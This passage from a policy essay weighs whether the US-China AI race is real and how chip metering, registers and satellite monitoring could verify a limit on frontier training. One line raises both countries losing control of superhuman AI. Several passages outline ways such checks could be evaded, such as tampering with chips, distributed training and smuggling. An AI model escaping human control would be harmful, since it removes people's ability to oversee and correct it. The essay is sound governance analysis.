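The chance of disaster rises from 17% to 26%. There is no good way to tell whether real export controls have this effect. Beijing resents them, but a government that sees AI mainly as an industrial technology may regard them as a trade dispute rather than a threat to its survival.

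Aschenbrenner also feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, which is a serious reason to prefer an American lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could also help a dictator in the United States. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires China either to accept American terms or to lose a confrontation that does only tolerable damage, and China's nuclear weapons make both unlikely.

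### Is the race a self-fulfilling story?

Some critics think the race exists mainly because Americans keep talking about it. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. The story gives companies an argument against regulation. It has also influenced official advice. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended building AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project.

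Rendall and colleagues take a similar view in their 2026 paper. They see little of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, and they point out that a US government fully committed to racing would hardly have let Nvidia sell H200s to China. They warn that a race would bring three dangers:

1. The United States might lose.
2. Fear of a shift in power could cause a war, perhaps a nuclear one.
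3. Both countries might lose control of AI that is much more intelligent than people.

The third danger makes this contest different from most arms races because the winner could suffer as much as the loser. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the United States to avoid provoking China into a race it hasn't clearly joined. They also recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, since neither side wanted the other to have an accident.

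This critique's main weakness is that it relies heavily on what China does and says in public. Qian's examples show that Chinese companies can work on self-improving AI without announcing it. They also have commercial reasons to do so, and those reasons would remain even if American politicians stopped using the word "race". Restraint based on China's present aims could fail if those aims changed. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst whom Qian quotes, worries that a government that becomes convinced late will have to pay more to catch up and may act dangerously.

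American rhetoric could still strongly influence whether Beijing explores AGI or races for it. Trump adopted the term "super intelligence" in September 2026, and China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The reply may have been politeness before a summit, but it shows that Chinese officials were paying attention.

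### Chips as a way to check an agreement

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed to "joint guardrails" for AI, and his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use it (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this would work. Counting chips wouldn't help verify the military promise, because a drone can choose its own target with a phone-class processor.

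A limit on training frontier models would be easier to check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three useful properties of compute: inspectors can detect it, governments can deny access to it, and both can measure it. Software methods have none of these properties. A data centre with 50,000 H100s, for example, draws about 70 megawatts and gives off heat that satellites can detect.

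To check such a limit, inspectors would need to answer three questions.

- How many chips does each country have? Factories could record every advanced chip they make, and inspectors could compare the register with what they find in data centres.
- Where are the chips? Electricity records, infrared images and visits can reveal large undeclared sites.
- What are the chips doing? Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, preferably without seeing a company's secrets.

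Software can recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy, but only where the operator isn't trying to hide it. A better method would be a meter inside each chip that counts its operations and reports them in a form the owner can't forge. Nvidia's H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be in general use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

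The meters needn't be unbreakable. A government with a good laboratory could probably alter a few chips, but altering tens of thousands would be slow and expensive. Ansari therefore recommends doing what international nuclear inspectors do, which is to rely on seals that show signs of tampering.

Two trends would make any limit harder to enforce. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, a model that takes 50,000 chips to train today would take about 8,300 next year and 1,400 the year after. Those 1,400 chips would need only about two megawatts. Developers are also learning to spread training across distant sites. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters this way, which is tiny compared with a frontier model, but the method is improving.

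### How Chinese chip production would weaken it

Concentrated production makes it more practical to meter AI chips. TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, so a few governments could require a meter in almost all of them, even if buyers objected. Chinese designers will provide only about 4% of the world's new compute in 2026.

But Washington would most want to check that 4%, which is enough for 22 clusters, each as powerful as 50,000 H100s. The United States can't require a meter in a chip that SMIC makes for Huawei, so China would have to agree to it. China might also refuse to rely on American chips that another government could switch off. Ansari mentions designs in which several governments would have to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

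Verification would still be possible if China produced more chips. SMIC and Huawei need large factories, which satellites can spot during construction, and nearly all Chinese HBM will come from a few companies. If Beijing agreed to inspections, inspectors would have only one more group of factories to watch. But increased Chinese production would give China more bargaining power, and the United States could no longer impose checks through its allies' factories.

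Smuggling already makes an agreement harder to check, because inspectors need an accurate count of existing chips before they can notice any that are missing. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of smuggled compute differ by enough to fill 26 clusters of 50,000 H100s each. Export controls help keep advanced production concentrated for now, but they also give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips. An agreement would be easiest to check if China declared its chips while it still made few of its own, but secure meters probably won't be ready until the 2030s, when China may be making many more.
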